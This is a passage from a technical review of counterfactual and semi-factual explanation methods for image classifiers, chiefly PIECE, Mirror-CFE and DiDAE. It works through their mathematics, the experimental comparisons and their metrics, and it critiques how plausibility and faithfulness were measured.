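PIECE first chooses another class to compare the query with. If the network misclassified the query, PIECE uses the correct class. For example, it compares an 8 that the network mistook for a 3 with other 8s. If the network was right, PIECE adjusts the input of a GAN to make the network less and less confident in its original answer, and uses the first new class that the network predicts.

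The first class reached along such a path may not be the one a person would have chosen. In *Learning Analogies between Classes to Create Counterfactual Explanations*, Ye, Leake and colleagues (2024) gradually changed one latent feature of a VAE to turn a 1 into a 9, and the digit became a 7 on the way.

The features that PIECE edits come from the layer just before the output. The neurons in this layer use ReLU, so each value is either zero or positive, and a neuron may be silent for a large share of the images. An ordinary bell curve fits such data badly. Kenny and Keane therefore fit a hurdle model to each neuron, using training images of the other class. In the form that Aryal and Keane give, with $z_i$ for the value of neuron $i$, the model is

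$$p(z_i)=(1-\theta_i)\,\delta(z_i)+\theta_i f_i(z_i),\qquad z_i\ge 0$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the probability that the neuron is active for an image of the other class, and $\delta(z_i)$ is 1 if $z_i$ is zero and 0 otherwise. The function $f_i$ is the probability density of the neuron's activation when it is active.

A value is exceptional if it meets one of four conditions, each with a threshold of 0.05:

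- The neuron is silent for the query, but the probability of silence in the other class is below 0.05.
- The neuron is active for the query, but the probability of activity in the other class is below 0.05.
- The neuron is active in both, but its value for the query is improbably low for the other class.
- The neuron is active in both, but its value for the query is improbably high for the other class.

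Suppose the query is a 9, the other class is 4, and one neuron is inactive for the query. If that neuron is active for 98% of 4s, the probability that it is inactive is 0.02, which is below 0.05, so the value is exceptional. If the neuron is active for only 90% of 4s, the probability is 0.10 and PIECE does not change its value.

PIECE changes an exceptional value only if the change favours the other class. Suppose the expected value of the silent neuron is 1.5 and its weight for class 4 is 0.8. Replacing 0 with 1.5 raises the score for class 4 by 1.2, so PIECE makes the change. With a weight of −0.8, the same replacement would lower the score by 1.2, and PIECE would skip it.

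If this rule uses only the score for the other class, as Ye and colleagues describe it, it can allow a change that raises the score for 9 more than the score for 4, which moves the query away from the boundary. The rule also keeps exceptional values that already favour the other class, so the final layer can give the edited vector a higher score for 4 than it gives an ordinary 4.

### Where the semi-factual stops

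PIECE makes the remaining changes in order of probability, starting with the value that is least likely in the other class. After each change, the final layer shows which class the edited vector now belongs to. In the following invented example, the score for 9 is initially 3.0 points higher than the score for 4, and neuron C is the silent neuron from above:

| Neuron changed | Probability of its value in class 4 | Lead of 9 over 4 after the change |
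|---|---|---|
| none | | 3.0 |
| A | 0.001 | 2.6 |
| B | 0.01 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.03 | −0.6 |
| E | 0.04 | −2.0 |

The semi-factual is the vector after changing A, B and C, because also changing D would turn the 9 into a 4. A method that minimizes the change would use the vector after D as its counterfactual. PIECE normally changes E too, so its counterfactual is well inside the new class.

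To turn the edited vector $z'$ into a picture, PIECE searches for an input $u'$ to the GAN's generator $G$ that makes the mismatch in features as small as possible:

$$u'=\arg\min_u\|F(G(u))-z'\|^2$$

The search starts from an input that already approximately reproduces the query. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) reports that an earlier version of PIECE had no GAN and instead retrieved the training image whose features were closest to the edited ones. That image is certain to be real, but it differs from the query in many ways unrelated to the edit.

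The features of the finished image rarely match $z'$ exactly, which matters most for semi-factuals because they lie close to the boundary. In the example, the semi-factual has a margin of only 0.3, so a mismatch that reduces the margin by slightly more than that would change its class to 4. The full counterfactual has a margin of 2.0 and can tolerate a larger mismatch. Running the classifier on the finished image shows whether it still has the same class as $z'$, but not whether it contains the intended changes. Checking those requires comparing $F(G(u'))$ with $z'$ neuron by neuron.

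The formula also contains no term that keeps the image close to the query. If the classifier ignores how slanted a digit is, two images with different slants can have the same features, so the search may return either. The viewer may then see a change in slant that was not part of the edit. Chowdhury and colleagues raise a similar concern, grouping PIECE with methods whose results can diverge from the input because they depend on a pretrained decoder.

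### The experiments of 2020

Kenny and Keane ran two experiments. The first tested counterfactuals for 163 MNIST digits and 60 CIFAR-10 photographs. The rival methods were:

- Min-Edit, which adjusts the GAN's input until the class changes and then stops
- C-Min-Edit, which does the same with an added penalty for moving away from the query
- CEM, an early version of the search for pertinent negatives
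- Proto-CF, which pulls the query towards a prototype, a typical example of the new class

Nobody had collected counterfactuals that people considered good, so the experiment relied on six automatic measures of plausibility:

- MC-Mean is the classifier's average confidence in the new class over many runs, each with a different random set of neurons switched off. Higher is better.
- MC-STD is how much that confidence varies between runs. Lower is better.
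- NN-Dist is the distance to the nearest training example. Lower is better.
- IM1 compares two autoencoders, one trained on the new class and one on the original class. It divides the first one's reconstruction error by the second one's, so lower is better.
- IM2 measures how much the reconstruction by the new class's autoencoder differs from that by an autoencoder trained on all classes. Lower is better.
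- R%-Sub uses the counterfactuals as the training data for a simple nearest-neighbour classifier and measures how well it classifies the real test images. Higher is better.

Kenny and Keane concluded that PIECE generated the most plausible counterfactuals. The differences were statistically significant in every comparison except IM1 on CIFAR-10. In the abstract of the AAAI 2021 version, they more cautiously call the counterfactuals "highly plausible".

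The second experiment tested semi-factuals for 60 MNIST digits. Semi-factuals scored higher the further their pixels were from the query's, and PIECE scored highest. The experiment also showed that semi-factuals further from the query tend to be less plausible.

Pixel distance is a weak measure of how convincing a semi-factual is, and the GAN's reconstruction error inflates the distance. If all the methods start from the same reconstruction, this error affects them about equally, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the distances. A person might still find a small gap in the loop of a 9 more striking than a larger change in line thickness.

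The six measures in the first experiment assess plausibility more than faithfulness. A method that ignored the query's features and returned a random training image that the network puts in the new class would reveal nothing about why the network classified the query as it did. Yet its NN-Dist would be zero, and it would probably do well on IM1, IM2 and R%-Sub because the image would be a genuine member of the class. MC-Mean and MC-STD do use the classifier being explained, but any image it classifies confidently will score well on them.

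### Going further or choosing better

PIECE replaced every exceptional value in the first experiment, while the two min-edit methods stopped at the decision boundary. An image deep inside a class is likely to look more typical of it than one at the edge, regardless of how the method chose its changes. The experiment therefore could not separate the effect of choosing exceptional features from the effect of moving further into the class.

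Ye and colleagues later ran a comparison that helps to separate the two. They used 41 digits that the network had misclassified, and added a version of PIECE that changes one feature at a time and stops as soon as the network gives the correct answer. They also tested an alternative that chooses features using a ranking from a separate network, which had learned how images in two given classes typically differ. This alternative changed the same number of features as PIECE and also set them to their expected values. It also had a version that stopped once the network gave the correct answer.

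| Method | Stops at the boundary | NN-Dist | IM1 | IM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIECE | no | 0.411 | 3.005 | 0.064 |
| Alternative ranking | no | 0.626 | 2.338 | 0.064 |
| PIECE, one feature at a time | yes | 1.029 | 2.227 | 0.072 |
| Alternative ranking, one feature at a time | yes | 1.014 | 2.607 | 0.073 |
| Min-Edit | yes | 1.066 | 3.897 | 0.067 |

Lower scores are better on all three metrics. On NN-Dist, full PIECE beat Min-Edit by 0.655, but by only 0.037 when it stopped at the boundary, as Min-Edit does. About 94% of the advantage therefore came from continuing past the boundary. On IM1, by contrast, PIECE beat Min-Edit by more when it stopped at the boundary. On IM2, stopping there made PIECE slightly worse than Min-Edit.

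The alternative ranking produced different images of about the same quality. It scored worse than full PIECE on NN-Dist, better on IM1 and the same on IM2. Much of the plausibility therefore seems to come from setting features to values that are normal in the new class and generating the image with a GAN, and less from the test for exceptional values.

The two measures of confidence are hard to interpret. For full PIECE, MC-Mean was 90,591 and MC-STD was 248,393, so these cannot be probabilities. A few images with enormous values could dominate the averages on such an open-ended scale. Full PIECE had by far the best MC-Mean and by far the worst MC-STD, which may only mean that its scores were larger. With only 41 digits and no significance tests, the smaller differences in the table may also be due to chance.

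### Rare values and important values

Although PIECE works in the classifier's own feature space, it chooses features by how rare their values are, not by how much they contribute to the decision. It first replaces a value found in only 0.1% of 4s, even if that neuron barely affects either score. PIECE does not treat a value found in 6% of 4s as exceptional, so it leaves that value unchanged even if it is the main reason the network classified the image as a 9. The counterfactual therefore shows what is unusual about the query as a 4, which may differ from what made the network classify it as a 9.

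For semi-factuals, changing features that have little influence on the scores may even be an advantage on Kenny and Keane's measure, pixel distance. These changes barely reduce the predicted class's lead, so PIECE can make many of them before it reaches the boundary, and each one adds to the distance. The resulting image correctly shows that the network's prediction stays the same under all these changes together, but it shows less about how far a more influential feature could have changed.

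PIECE also tests each neuron separately, so it can miss unusual combinations of values. Suppose half of all 4s have an open top and the other half a closed one, and the network has a neuron for each shape. No 4 activates both neurons, but a query that does would have no exceptional values, because each neuron is active in half of the class. Separate tests can also flag too many values. In a layer with 100 neurons, an ordinary 4 may well have five or more values that fall below the threshold by chance.

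A related problem is that an expected value may not be typical. If a neuron has a value near 1 for half of the 4s and near 5 for the rest, its average is about 3, a value it has for hardly any 4. Setting many neurons to their averages at once can produce a vector unlike that of any real image. The GAN then generates the closest image possible, so the picture stays plausible but no longer shows the edit exactly. Modeling how the neurons vary together would avoid some of these problems, but it would require far more data than fitting one hurdle model per neuron.

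### How people correct a misclassified image

PIECE goes well past the boundary, which conflicts with the usual advice to change as little as possible. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) tested that advice by asking people to make counterfactuals themselves. They trained a network on MNIST that classified 98.93% of the test digits correctly, and randomly selected 50 of the 107 it got wrong. They showed 42 computer science students each digit with the network's answer and the correct answer. The students then used a simple tool for drawing and erasing pixels to edit the digit and help the program label it correctly. Half of them were also told to make the smallest changes possible.

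Delaney and colleagues compared the edited digits with the results of four methods: Min-Edit, CEM, REVISE and VLK (another name for Proto-CF). Their Min-Edit was the pixel search of Wachter and colleagues, not the GAN-based method of the same name in Kenny and Keane's experiments. The comparison did not include PIECE.

People changed the digits significantly more than Min-Edit, CEM and VLK did. Students told to change as little as possible made smaller edits than the other students, but still larger ones than the three methods. But REVISE changed the pixels more than people did when Delaney and colleagues added up the absolute differences, and about as much when they used Euclidean distance.

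A similar amount of change did not make the REVISE images similar to the human ones in other respects, as the scores for the digits show:

| Source of the counterfactuals | MC-Mean | IM1 (lower is better) | 10-LOF | R%-Sub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-Edit | 0.62 | 1.01 | 0.04 | 42.72 |
| CEM | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 43.17 |
| VLK | 0.66 | 1.01 | 0.08 | 49.25 |
| REVISE | 0.33 | 1.04 | 0.32 | 45.76 |
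| People | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 50.05 |

Higher is better in all columns except IM1. 10-LOF compares how densely real images surround the counterfactual with how densely they surround its neighbours. The network was far more confident about the human counterfactuals than about any others. The human counterfactuals also scored slightly better on IM1 and R%-Sub, but REVISE had by far the best 10-LOF despite having the worst MC-Mean. Delaney and colleagues conclude that human counterfactuals represent their class better than those from any of the methods, but not all of these measures support that conclusion.

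Delaney and colleagues also compared the counterfactuals with prototypes, which are images that an algorithm selected as representative of each class. They measured the similarity of two images by comparing how training on each would change the network's weights. By this measure, the human counterfactuals were closer to the prototypes of the correct class than the counterfactuals from any of the four methods were.

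In a smaller study, five people edited 30 doodles that a second network had misclassified. The doodles showed five kinds of object, including bicycles, mushrooms and pizzas. When the network classified a helicopter as a mushroom, people added rotor blades, while REVISE found no counterfactual and the other methods made changes too small to notice. The human counterfactuals were again closest to the prototypes. They scored 55.98 on R%-Sub against 49.42 for the next best method, a larger lead than for digits. Five participants are too few to show how people in general would edit such pictures.

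Each method produced one counterfactual per image, so Delaney and colleagues averaged all the participants' edits of an image into one before making the comparison. This makes the finding about large edits more convincing, because the distance from the query to an average picture is never greater than the average distance to the individual pictures. But it may make the comparison with prototypes less convincing, because averaging cancels out individual quirks, so the average may look more typical of the class than most of the drawings did.

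The instructions may also have encouraged large edits. Someone who wants a program to recognise a 5, and doesn't know how the program works, will sensibly draw a very clear 5. The participants never saw the network's features or tried smaller edits to find where its answer changed, so their counterfactuals show what people think a 5 should look like. That makes them a usable standard for plausibility but not for faithfulness. They offer some support for PIECE's choice to go beyond the boundary, but only a test that includes PIECE could show whether its images resemble those that people make.

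## Moving features across the decision boundary

PIECE edits a feature vector one neuron at a time, choosing neurons by how rare their values are. *Looking in the Mirror*, by Chowdhury and colleagues, presents Mirror-CFE, a counterfactual explanation (CFE) method that instead moves the whole vector in a straight line towards another class. The line meets the decision boundary at a right angle, so each feature moves in proportion to its influence on the choice between the two classes.

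### The boundary as a mirror

Let $w=w_t-w_s$ be the classifier's weights for the target class $t$ minus its weights for the source class $s$, the query's class. Let $b$ be the target class's constant minus the source class's. The target class's score minus the source class's score is then $w\cdot z+b$, which is negative for the query. This difference is zero on the decision boundary, a hyperplane perpendicular to $w$.

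The shortest way to the boundary is therefore along $w$. Adding $tw$ to $z$ raises the lead by $t\|w\|^2$, so the lead reaches zero when $t=-(w\cdot z+b)/\|w\|^2$. The resulting vector is the query's projection, the point on the boundary closest to it. Moving the same distance again gives the query's reflection, which lies as far behind the boundary as the query lies in front of it. A step factor $k$ covers the whole path:

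$$z_k=z-2k\,\frac{w\cdot z+b}{\|w\|^2}\,w,\qquad w\cdot z_k+b=(1-2k)(w\cdot z+b)$$

The path starts at the query ($k=0$), crosses the boundary at $k=0.5$ and ends at the reflection ($k=1$). Vectors with $k$ below 0.5 are semi-factuals, and those with $k$ above 0.5 are counterfactuals. If only these two classes are considered, the probability of the target class is $1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot z_k+b)})$.

Take a classifier with two features, $w=(3,4)$ and $b=0$, and a query at $(-0.6,-0.3)$. The lead is $-1.8-1.2=-3$ and $\|w\|^2$ is 25, so the projection is the query plus $0.12\times(3,4)$:

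| $k$ | Vector | Lead of the target class | Probability of the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (query) | (−0.60, −0.30) | −3.0 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 (semi-factual) | (−0.31, 0.08) | −0.6 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 (projection) | (−0.24, 0.18) | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 (counterfactual) | (−0.17, 0.28) | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| 1 (reflection) | (0.12, 0.66) | 3.0 | 0.95 |

At the reflection, the two classes have swapped probabilities. A user can also ask for a particular confidence, such as a probability of 0.70, which requires a lead of 0.85. The vector reaches that lead at $k=0.64$, and no other vector with the same lead is closer to the query.

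Chowdhury and colleagues' printed formula divides by the length of $w$ only once, so it is exact only if that length is 1. In the example the length is 5, so the formula would move the vector five times too far. The vector would cross the boundary at $k=0.1$ and reach $(1.2, 2.1)$ at $k=0.5$, where the lead is already 12. The error changes where each $k$ falls on the line, but not the line itself. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) inverts the score of a linear probe in the same way, and its formula divides correctly when the step is in the direction of $w$.

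With more than two classes, a third class may score highest at the reflection. Chowdhury and colleagues then search numerically for a vector that swaps the source and target scores and leaves all other scores unchanged, and draw the straight line to that vector instead. Solving a set of linear equations should normally give such a vector directly, because the scores are linear and there are many more features than classes. The main experiments use pairs of classes, but results for all ten classes were similar on digits and clothes.

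The geometry does not ensure that $z_k$ is plausible. These experiments use ResNet features, which are averages of ReLU outputs and so cannot be negative. A reflection can push some of them below zero, giving a feature vector that no image can have. Chowdhury and colleagues offer a two-dimensional map of the feature space as evidence that the reflections are realistic, since they fall inside the target class's cluster. Such maps distort distances, so this is weak evidence about a space with hundreds of dimensions.

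### Training a decoder to draw the path

Mirror-CFE leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a decoder $G$ to draw the vectors. Four of its five losses are standard:

- The classification loss asks the classifier to give the drawing $G(z_k)$ the same probabilities as the vector $z_k$, not just the same top class.
- The adversarial loss rewards drawings that a discriminator cannot tell from real images, as in a GAN.
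- The reconstruction loss compares a real image with its reconstruction, pixel by pixel.
- The feature reconstruction loss compares $z_k$ with the features of its drawing, $F(G(z_k))$.

A near-copy of the query with a little adversarial noise could satisfy all four. The fifth, which Chowdhury and colleagues call the triangulation loss, replaces the simple penalty for differing from the query that had led to such images. For a query $x_s$ and a real image $x_t$ of the target class, it asks distances between images to have the same ratio as distances between feature vectors:

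$$\frac{|x_k-x_t|}{|x_s-x_k|}\approx\frac{\|z_k-z_t\|}{\|z_s-z_k\|}=\beta$$

Suppose $z_k$ is at distance 2 from the query's vector and 6 from the target image's, so $\beta=3$. If the drawing differs from the target image by 0.30 per pixel, it should differ from the query by about 0.10. The usual tolerance of 20% allows 0.08 to 0.12, so the loss penalises a near-copy that differs from the query by only 0.001. For semi-factuals, the loss uses other images of the source class instead of target images.

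Because the decoder can generate an image from any point on the line, users can watch the image change gradually. Chowdhury and colleagues contrast this with methods that return a single counterfactual, but *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* already describes a series of images that cross the boundary step by step, with a "tuning knob" for the user. Zhao and colleagues' path between a digit and its guide is similar.

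Chowdhury and colleagues also suggest that the changes that appear early in a transition are the most critical, while later ones are merely good to have. The feature vectors don't support this, because all features move together in fixed proportions along a straight line, and none changes before the others. If the loop of a digit opens before its stem straightens, that order comes from how the decoder turns the vectors into images.

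### Details that do not pass through the vector

For small greyscale images, the decoder needs only $z_k$. With larger images, the decoder produced blurry or artificial-looking images from $z_k$ alone. A ResNet's last layer computes a grid of feature vectors, one for each region of the image, and $z$ is their average. The average retains little information about where anything is, and earlier layers have already discarded much of the fine texture.

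Chowdhury and colleagues therefore add skip connections, which pass features from earlier layers of the classifier straight to the decoder. These features contain the query's colours, textures and outlines, and they stay the same however far $z$ moves. Two further components bring them partly under the control of the edited vector:

- An editor combines the earlier features with an edited version of the last layer's grid. To build that grid, the method adds the same shift to every position, which is the smallest change to the grid that produces the average $z_k$.
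- A mask limits the edit to the regions that matter most for the source or target class, according to a class activation map. Outside the mask, the query's own features go to the decoder unchanged.

They tested these components on portraits from CelebA-HQ, where the task was to open or close the mouth slightly:

| Version | Validity | Pixel distance | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip connections without the editor | 0.03 | 0.07 | 4.2 |
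| Editor without the mask | 0.78 | 0.14 | 40.1 |
| Editor and mask | 0.94 | 0.08 | 9.0 |

Without the editor, the decoder nearly always redrew the query despite the edited vector. The full version produces the intended class for 94% of the faces, so the vector controls the class, but it has much less control over the picture. Most of the face comes through the skip connections, the mask determines where changes can appear, and the trained editor helps determine what they look like. All of this information comes from the classifier being explained rather than a separate encoder, which is an advantage over searching through a GAN. But, as with PIECE, many different images can have the edited features, and a decoder trained differently might draw another one.

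The mask also affects how a transition looks. Its threshold falls as $k$ rises, within set limits, so larger regions can change. A viewer who sees a change spread from the lips to the cheeks may conclude that the cheeks matter less to the classifier, when the mask had excluded them at first.

The mask requires a classifier that averages its last grid of features in this way. Most Transformers do not, and Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that applying the method to Transformers would require a substitute for the activation maps.

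An invertible classifier can turn edited features back into an image without a trained decoder. Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues (2019), in *Decision Explanation and Feature Importance for Invertible Networks*, built one from layers that can run backwards, so each grid of features corresponds to exactly one input. They projected the features onto the boundary between the two most likely classes and ran the network in reverse to get the image. As an 8 moved toward a 3, its left half faded, and as a 7 moved toward a 2, a line appeared at the bottom. Their reconstructions of ordinary photographs were accurate to about one part in a million, so the edited features determine the whole image.

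Because it needs an exact inverse, the method cannot explain an ordinary network, which discards information that no reverse pass can recover. It also has no loss that favours realistic images, so if invisible noise is enough to reach the boundary, the inverse may show only that noise. *Galaxy Morphology Classification with Counterfactual Explanation* (2025) combines the two approaches in a purpose-built classifier. An invertible network maps the edited vector back exactly to an autoencoder's latent space, and a trained decoder then turns the result into an image.

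### The comparison with five other methods

Chowdhury and colleagues compared Mirror-CFE with five methods on pairs of similar classes. They used three pairs of digits from MNIST, such as 4 and 9, three pairs of clothes from Fashion-MNIST, such as coats and shirts, and two types of blood cell from Blood-MNIST. Two of the methods were REVISE, which searches the latent space of a VAE, and CEM, the early search for pertinent negatives. The others were:

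- ExpGAN, which Samangouei, Saeedi and colleagues (2018) introduced in *ExplainGAN*. It trains a generator together with a network that selects the part of the image to redraw.
- C3LT, which Khorram and Li (2022) introduced in *Cycle-Consistent Counterfactuals by Latent Transformations*. It trains a small network to turn the latent vector of an image in one class into that of a counterfactual in another, and a second network to turn it back. Once trained, it needs no new search for each image.
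- PGD, a standard adversarial attack.

For Mirror-CFE, they scored both the reflection and the "first counterfactual", the first drawing along the path that the classifier puts in the target class. Each cell below gives validity before and after a slight blur, which is meant to destroy adversarial noise but leave meaningful changes intact:

| Method | Digits | Clothes | Blood cells |
|---|---|---|---|
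| PGD | 1.00 → 0.74 | 1.00 → 0.88 | 0.99 → 0.99 |
| REVISE | 0.02 → 0.15 | 0.19 → 0.08 | 0.11 → 0.37 |
| CEM | 0.03 → 0.16 | 0.10 → 0.04 | 0.14 → 0.44 |
| ExpGAN | 1.00 → 0.61 | 0.99 → 0.82 | 0.60 → 0.50 |
| C3LT | 1.00 → 0.79 | 1.00 → 0.87 | 0.99 → 0.99 |
| Mirror-CFE, first counterfactual | 1.00 → 0.99 | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.99 → 0.99 |
| Mirror-CFE, reflection | 1.00 → 0.99 | 0.99 → 0.96 | 0.99 → 0.98 |

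The average pixel distance from the query was as follows:

| Method | Digits | Clothes | Blood cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| REVISE | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| CEM | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| ExpGAN | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| C3LT | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Mirror-CFE, first counterfactual | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Mirror-CFE, reflection | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

REVISE and CEM were the only methods that sometimes failed to find a counterfactual. REVISE failed for 9.8% of the digits, 0.8% of the clothes and 21.1% of the blood cells. CEM failed for 16.7% of the digits and 46.4% of the clothes, but for none of the blood cells.

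Mirror-CFE's first counterfactuals have the best combination of validity and distance. Their validity before blurring is partly due to selection, since a first counterfactual is by definition an image that has changed class. Their distance is stronger evidence, because they stay closer to the query than C3LT's images do, by a wide margin for clothes and blood cells.

The scores for REVISE and CEM look too low. REVISE normally runs until the class changes, and it nearly always succeeded in Zaher and colleagues' experiment. Khorram and Li tested CEM on the same pairs of digits and clothes and found validity scores of 0.47 and 0.62, compared with 0.03 and 0.10 here. Khorram and Li used a different classifier and counted only images for which every method found an answer, so the figures are not directly comparable. But gaps this large suggest that the scores depend heavily on how researchers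 set up the competing methods.

### High scores for adversarial images

Khorram and Li warned that validity alone can mislead, because an adversarial attack scores almost 1.0. The comparison casts doubt on the proposed remedy, which is to measure validity after blurring. After blurring, the adversarial attack PGD still had a validity of 0.99 on blood cells and scored slightly higher than C3LT on clothes. Blurring also raised the validity of REVISE on digits from 0.02 to 0.15, so the blur itself moves some images into the target class. Blurring unaltered images from both classes would have shown how large this effect is.

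The clearest reason to doubt the measure is that it evidently misses some images that Chowdhury and colleagues themselves recognise as adversarial. They show seven examples and describe the first counterfactual as adversarial in three of them: a coat that becomes a shirt, a sneaker that becomes an ankle boot, and a blood cell. Yet first counterfactuals for clothes and blood cells score 0.99 after blurring. The first counterfactuals for digits look better, with small but meaningful changes to the strokes, and a T-shirt that becomes a pullover gains sleeves.

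The adversarial look fades as $k$ rises to 1, but the images then differ more from the query. The average distance roughly doubles for clothes and nearly triples for blood cells, whose FID also worsens from 86 to 133. Users must therefore choose between an image near the boundary and one they can interpret. As with the 9 that Altmeyer and colleagues turned into a 7, the uninterpretable image may describe the classifier more accurately, because only part of the reflection is needed to change the classifier's prediction.

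An ablation on clothes shows how much the triangulation loss helps:

| Version | Reflection | Other counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| With the triangulation loss | 0.949 → 0.960 | 0.989 → 0.990 |
| Without it | 0.971 → 0.921 | 0.994 → 0.996 |

The loss helps the reflections survive blurring, but it does not help the counterfactuals closer to the query, where adversarial images are the bigger problem. The ablation leaves out the simple distance penalty that had originally produced adversarial noise, so it does not measure how much the new loss improves on that penalty. The validity of 0.949 for reflections also conflicts with the 0.99 in the main comparison, although the other scores for that setting agree.

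On portraits, Chowdhury and colleagues compared Mirror-CFE only with C3LT. Mirror-CFE's first counterfactuals had a smaller pixel distance (0.08 against 0.21) and a better FID (8.8 against 35.3), but a lower validity (0.94 against 1.0). They also preserved the person's identity better. The skip connections probably explain most of these improvements, because C3LT generates the whole face from a GAN's latent vector. Mirror-CFE's pixel distance may be mostly reconstruction error, since the version without the editor hardly ever changed the class but still had a distance of 0.07.

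### Intended and obtained confidence

Mirror-CFE calculates the features and the confidence that a drawing should have before it makes the drawing. Chowdhury and colleagues use this to measure faithfulness in two ways. They compare the intended features with those of the finished drawing, and the intended confidence with the one the classifier gives it:

| Difference | Digits | Clothes | Blood cells |
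|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.085 |
| Confidence | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.015 |

The confidence is off by less than 3 percentage points on average, so the drawings usually have the intended effect on the classifier. The feature differences are harder to judge without knowing how far the vectors moved from their original positions.

Both measures closely match losses that the decoder was trained to minimise, so they mainly show that the training worked. They would not detect a decoder that achieves the right features with meaningless noise. Chowdhury and colleagues did not score other methods on them, arguing that only Mirror-CFE calculates intended values. That is true of the features, but researchers can give other methods a target confidence. *The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)* (2024) did so for C3LT by adding a loss term that ties the classifier's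 confidence to the one the user requested.

An average can also hide errors near the boundary. If the source class leads by 10 points, the probability of the target class is between 5% and 95% only for $k$ between about 0.35 and 0.65. Closer to either end of the path, a drawing only has to be a clear member of one class. One of the published transitions starts from a 4 that the classifier mistook for a 9. When $k$ is nearly 0.8, the top of the digit bends upwards and the confidence that it is a 4 rises sharply. Geometrically, the confidence should rise fastest at 0.5, so the drawing seems to change later than the feature vector does.

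Moving an image's features across the decision boundary can suggest what caused a mistake. In one example, the classifier has mistaken a checked coat for a shirt, and the checks disappear as the features move toward "coat". Many shirts in Fashion-MNIST are checked, so the pattern is a plausible cause. Someone could test this by removing only the checks from the original picture and running the classifier again.

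### A small step or the largest harmless one

Chowdhury and colleagues describe their semi-factuals as subtle changes to the query, whereas Aryal and Keane look for the largest harmless change to a key feature. Artelt and colleagues point out that researchers have not agreed on a formal definition. One version in their survey, Maximum Change Allowed, requires only that an input at least a given distance from the query has the same class. This version makes sense only for yes-or-no or categorical features, which can change only by a limited amount.

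The example with two features shows why continuous features need a further limit. The direction $(4,-3)$ runs parallel to the boundary, so adding any multiple of it to the query leaves the lead at −3. For example, the vector $(3.4,-3.3)$ is 5 units from the query, more than eight times as far as the boundary, and the probability of the target class is still 0.05. Mirror-CFE never moves in that direction, and its semi-factual at $k=0.4$ is 0.48 units from the query. Without a plausibility constraint, a method that changes a single key feature could raise the second feature from −0.3 to almost 0.45, or lower it indefinitely.

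Moving the query a long way parallel to the boundary shows which changes do not affect the classifier's choice between the two classes. Mirror-CFE's semi-factuals show how far the query can move towards the other class before the predicted class changes. Because they change every feature that influences the choice, they cannot show that any one feature matters less than it seemed.

One of Aryal and Keane's criteria for a good semi-factual is that people should find it convincing even though they may have expected the change to alter the outcome. A 9 whose loop has almost opened can meet this criterion, but the coat that turns into a shirt probably cannot. If the first counterfactual already looks like the original coat, the semi-factuals before it probably do too, and nobody would expect them to have a different class.

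## Editing the features of a frozen encoder

Mirror-CFE simultaneously changes all the features that influence a classifier's choice, so an edit for blond hair may also change a person's apparent sex. DiDAE (disentangled diffusion autoencoders), by Bender and colleagues, instead changes features along one direction at a time. It works in the feature space of a frozen, pretrained encoder such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions.

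Because the encoder never changes, researchers can prepare the directions and the decoder once and use them for many classifiers. Explaining an image then takes four steps:

1. The encoder $F$ turns the query into a feature vector $z$.
2. A dictionary, which is a collection of directions in feature space, splits $z$ into amounts of each direction.
3. DiDAE changes one of these amounts to the highest or lowest value that occurs in real data.
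4. A diffusion model draws the edited vector and keeps the details of the query that $z$ does not contain.

### Where the directions come from

In symbols, the dictionary and the edit are

$$z\approx\bar z+\sum_k c_k v_k,\qquad z'=z+(c_k'-c_k)\,v_k$$

Here $\bar z$ is the average feature vector, $v_k$ is a direction of length 1, and $c_k$ is the amount of that direction in the query. The edit replaces $c_k$ with $c_k'$. Bender and colleagues build dictionaries in three ways.

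If the training images have labels for attributes such as blond hair, a calculation called orthogonal Procrustes finds one direction for each attribute:

$$\min_V\|ZV-S\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad V^\top V=I$$

Each row of $Z$ is an image's feature vector minus the average, each row of $S$ holds the image's labels, and the columns of $V$ are the directions. The amount of each direction in an image's features then follows its label as closely as possible. The constraint keeps the directions at right angles, so editing along one doesn't change the amounts of the others.

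Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds, without labels, the direction in which the feature vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most, and so on. Bender and colleagues tried it on Square, a set of synthetic images of a small square on a plain background. SVD found separate directions for the brightness of the square and of the background, but its other two directions each mixed horizontal and vertical position. If the square's position varies equally horizontally and vertically, two diagonal axes describe it just as well, so SVD can't use variance to pick out the axes a person would choose.

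Neither calculation can return more perpendicular directions than the vector has features. A sparse autoencoder avoids this limit by learning many directions, called atoms, that need not be perpendicular, and rebuilding each vector from a few of them. For photographs, Bender and colleagues use a public dictionary of atoms that Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) trained on CLIP in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*. It has 6,144 atoms for a vector of 768 features. CLIP represents words and images in the same space, so Zaigrajew and colleagues could name an atom by finding the word whose vector is most similar to it. Only 140 atoms got names that passed their checks, such as "smile".

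They also used the atoms to edit vectors without turning them into images. One classifier predicted a person's sex from CLIP features. Adding more of the "bearded" or "glasses" atom to one woman's vector moved the classifier's prediction towards male, while adding more of the "blonde" atom moved it towards female.

### How far an edit goes

DiDAE records the lowest and highest amount of each direction in a set of validation images, and always moves to one of these two limits. A linear probe determines which one. If the probe's score is $P(z)=w\cdot z+b$, an edit of size $\delta$ along $v$ changes it to

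$$P(z+\delta v)=w\cdot z+\delta\,(w\cdot v)+b=P(z)+\delta\,(w\cdot v)$$

Setting this to zero gives the step that would just reach the decision boundary:

$$\delta^*=-\frac{P(z)}{w\cdot v}$$

DiDAE moves in the direction of $\delta^*$ as far as the data allow, whether or not this crosses the boundary.

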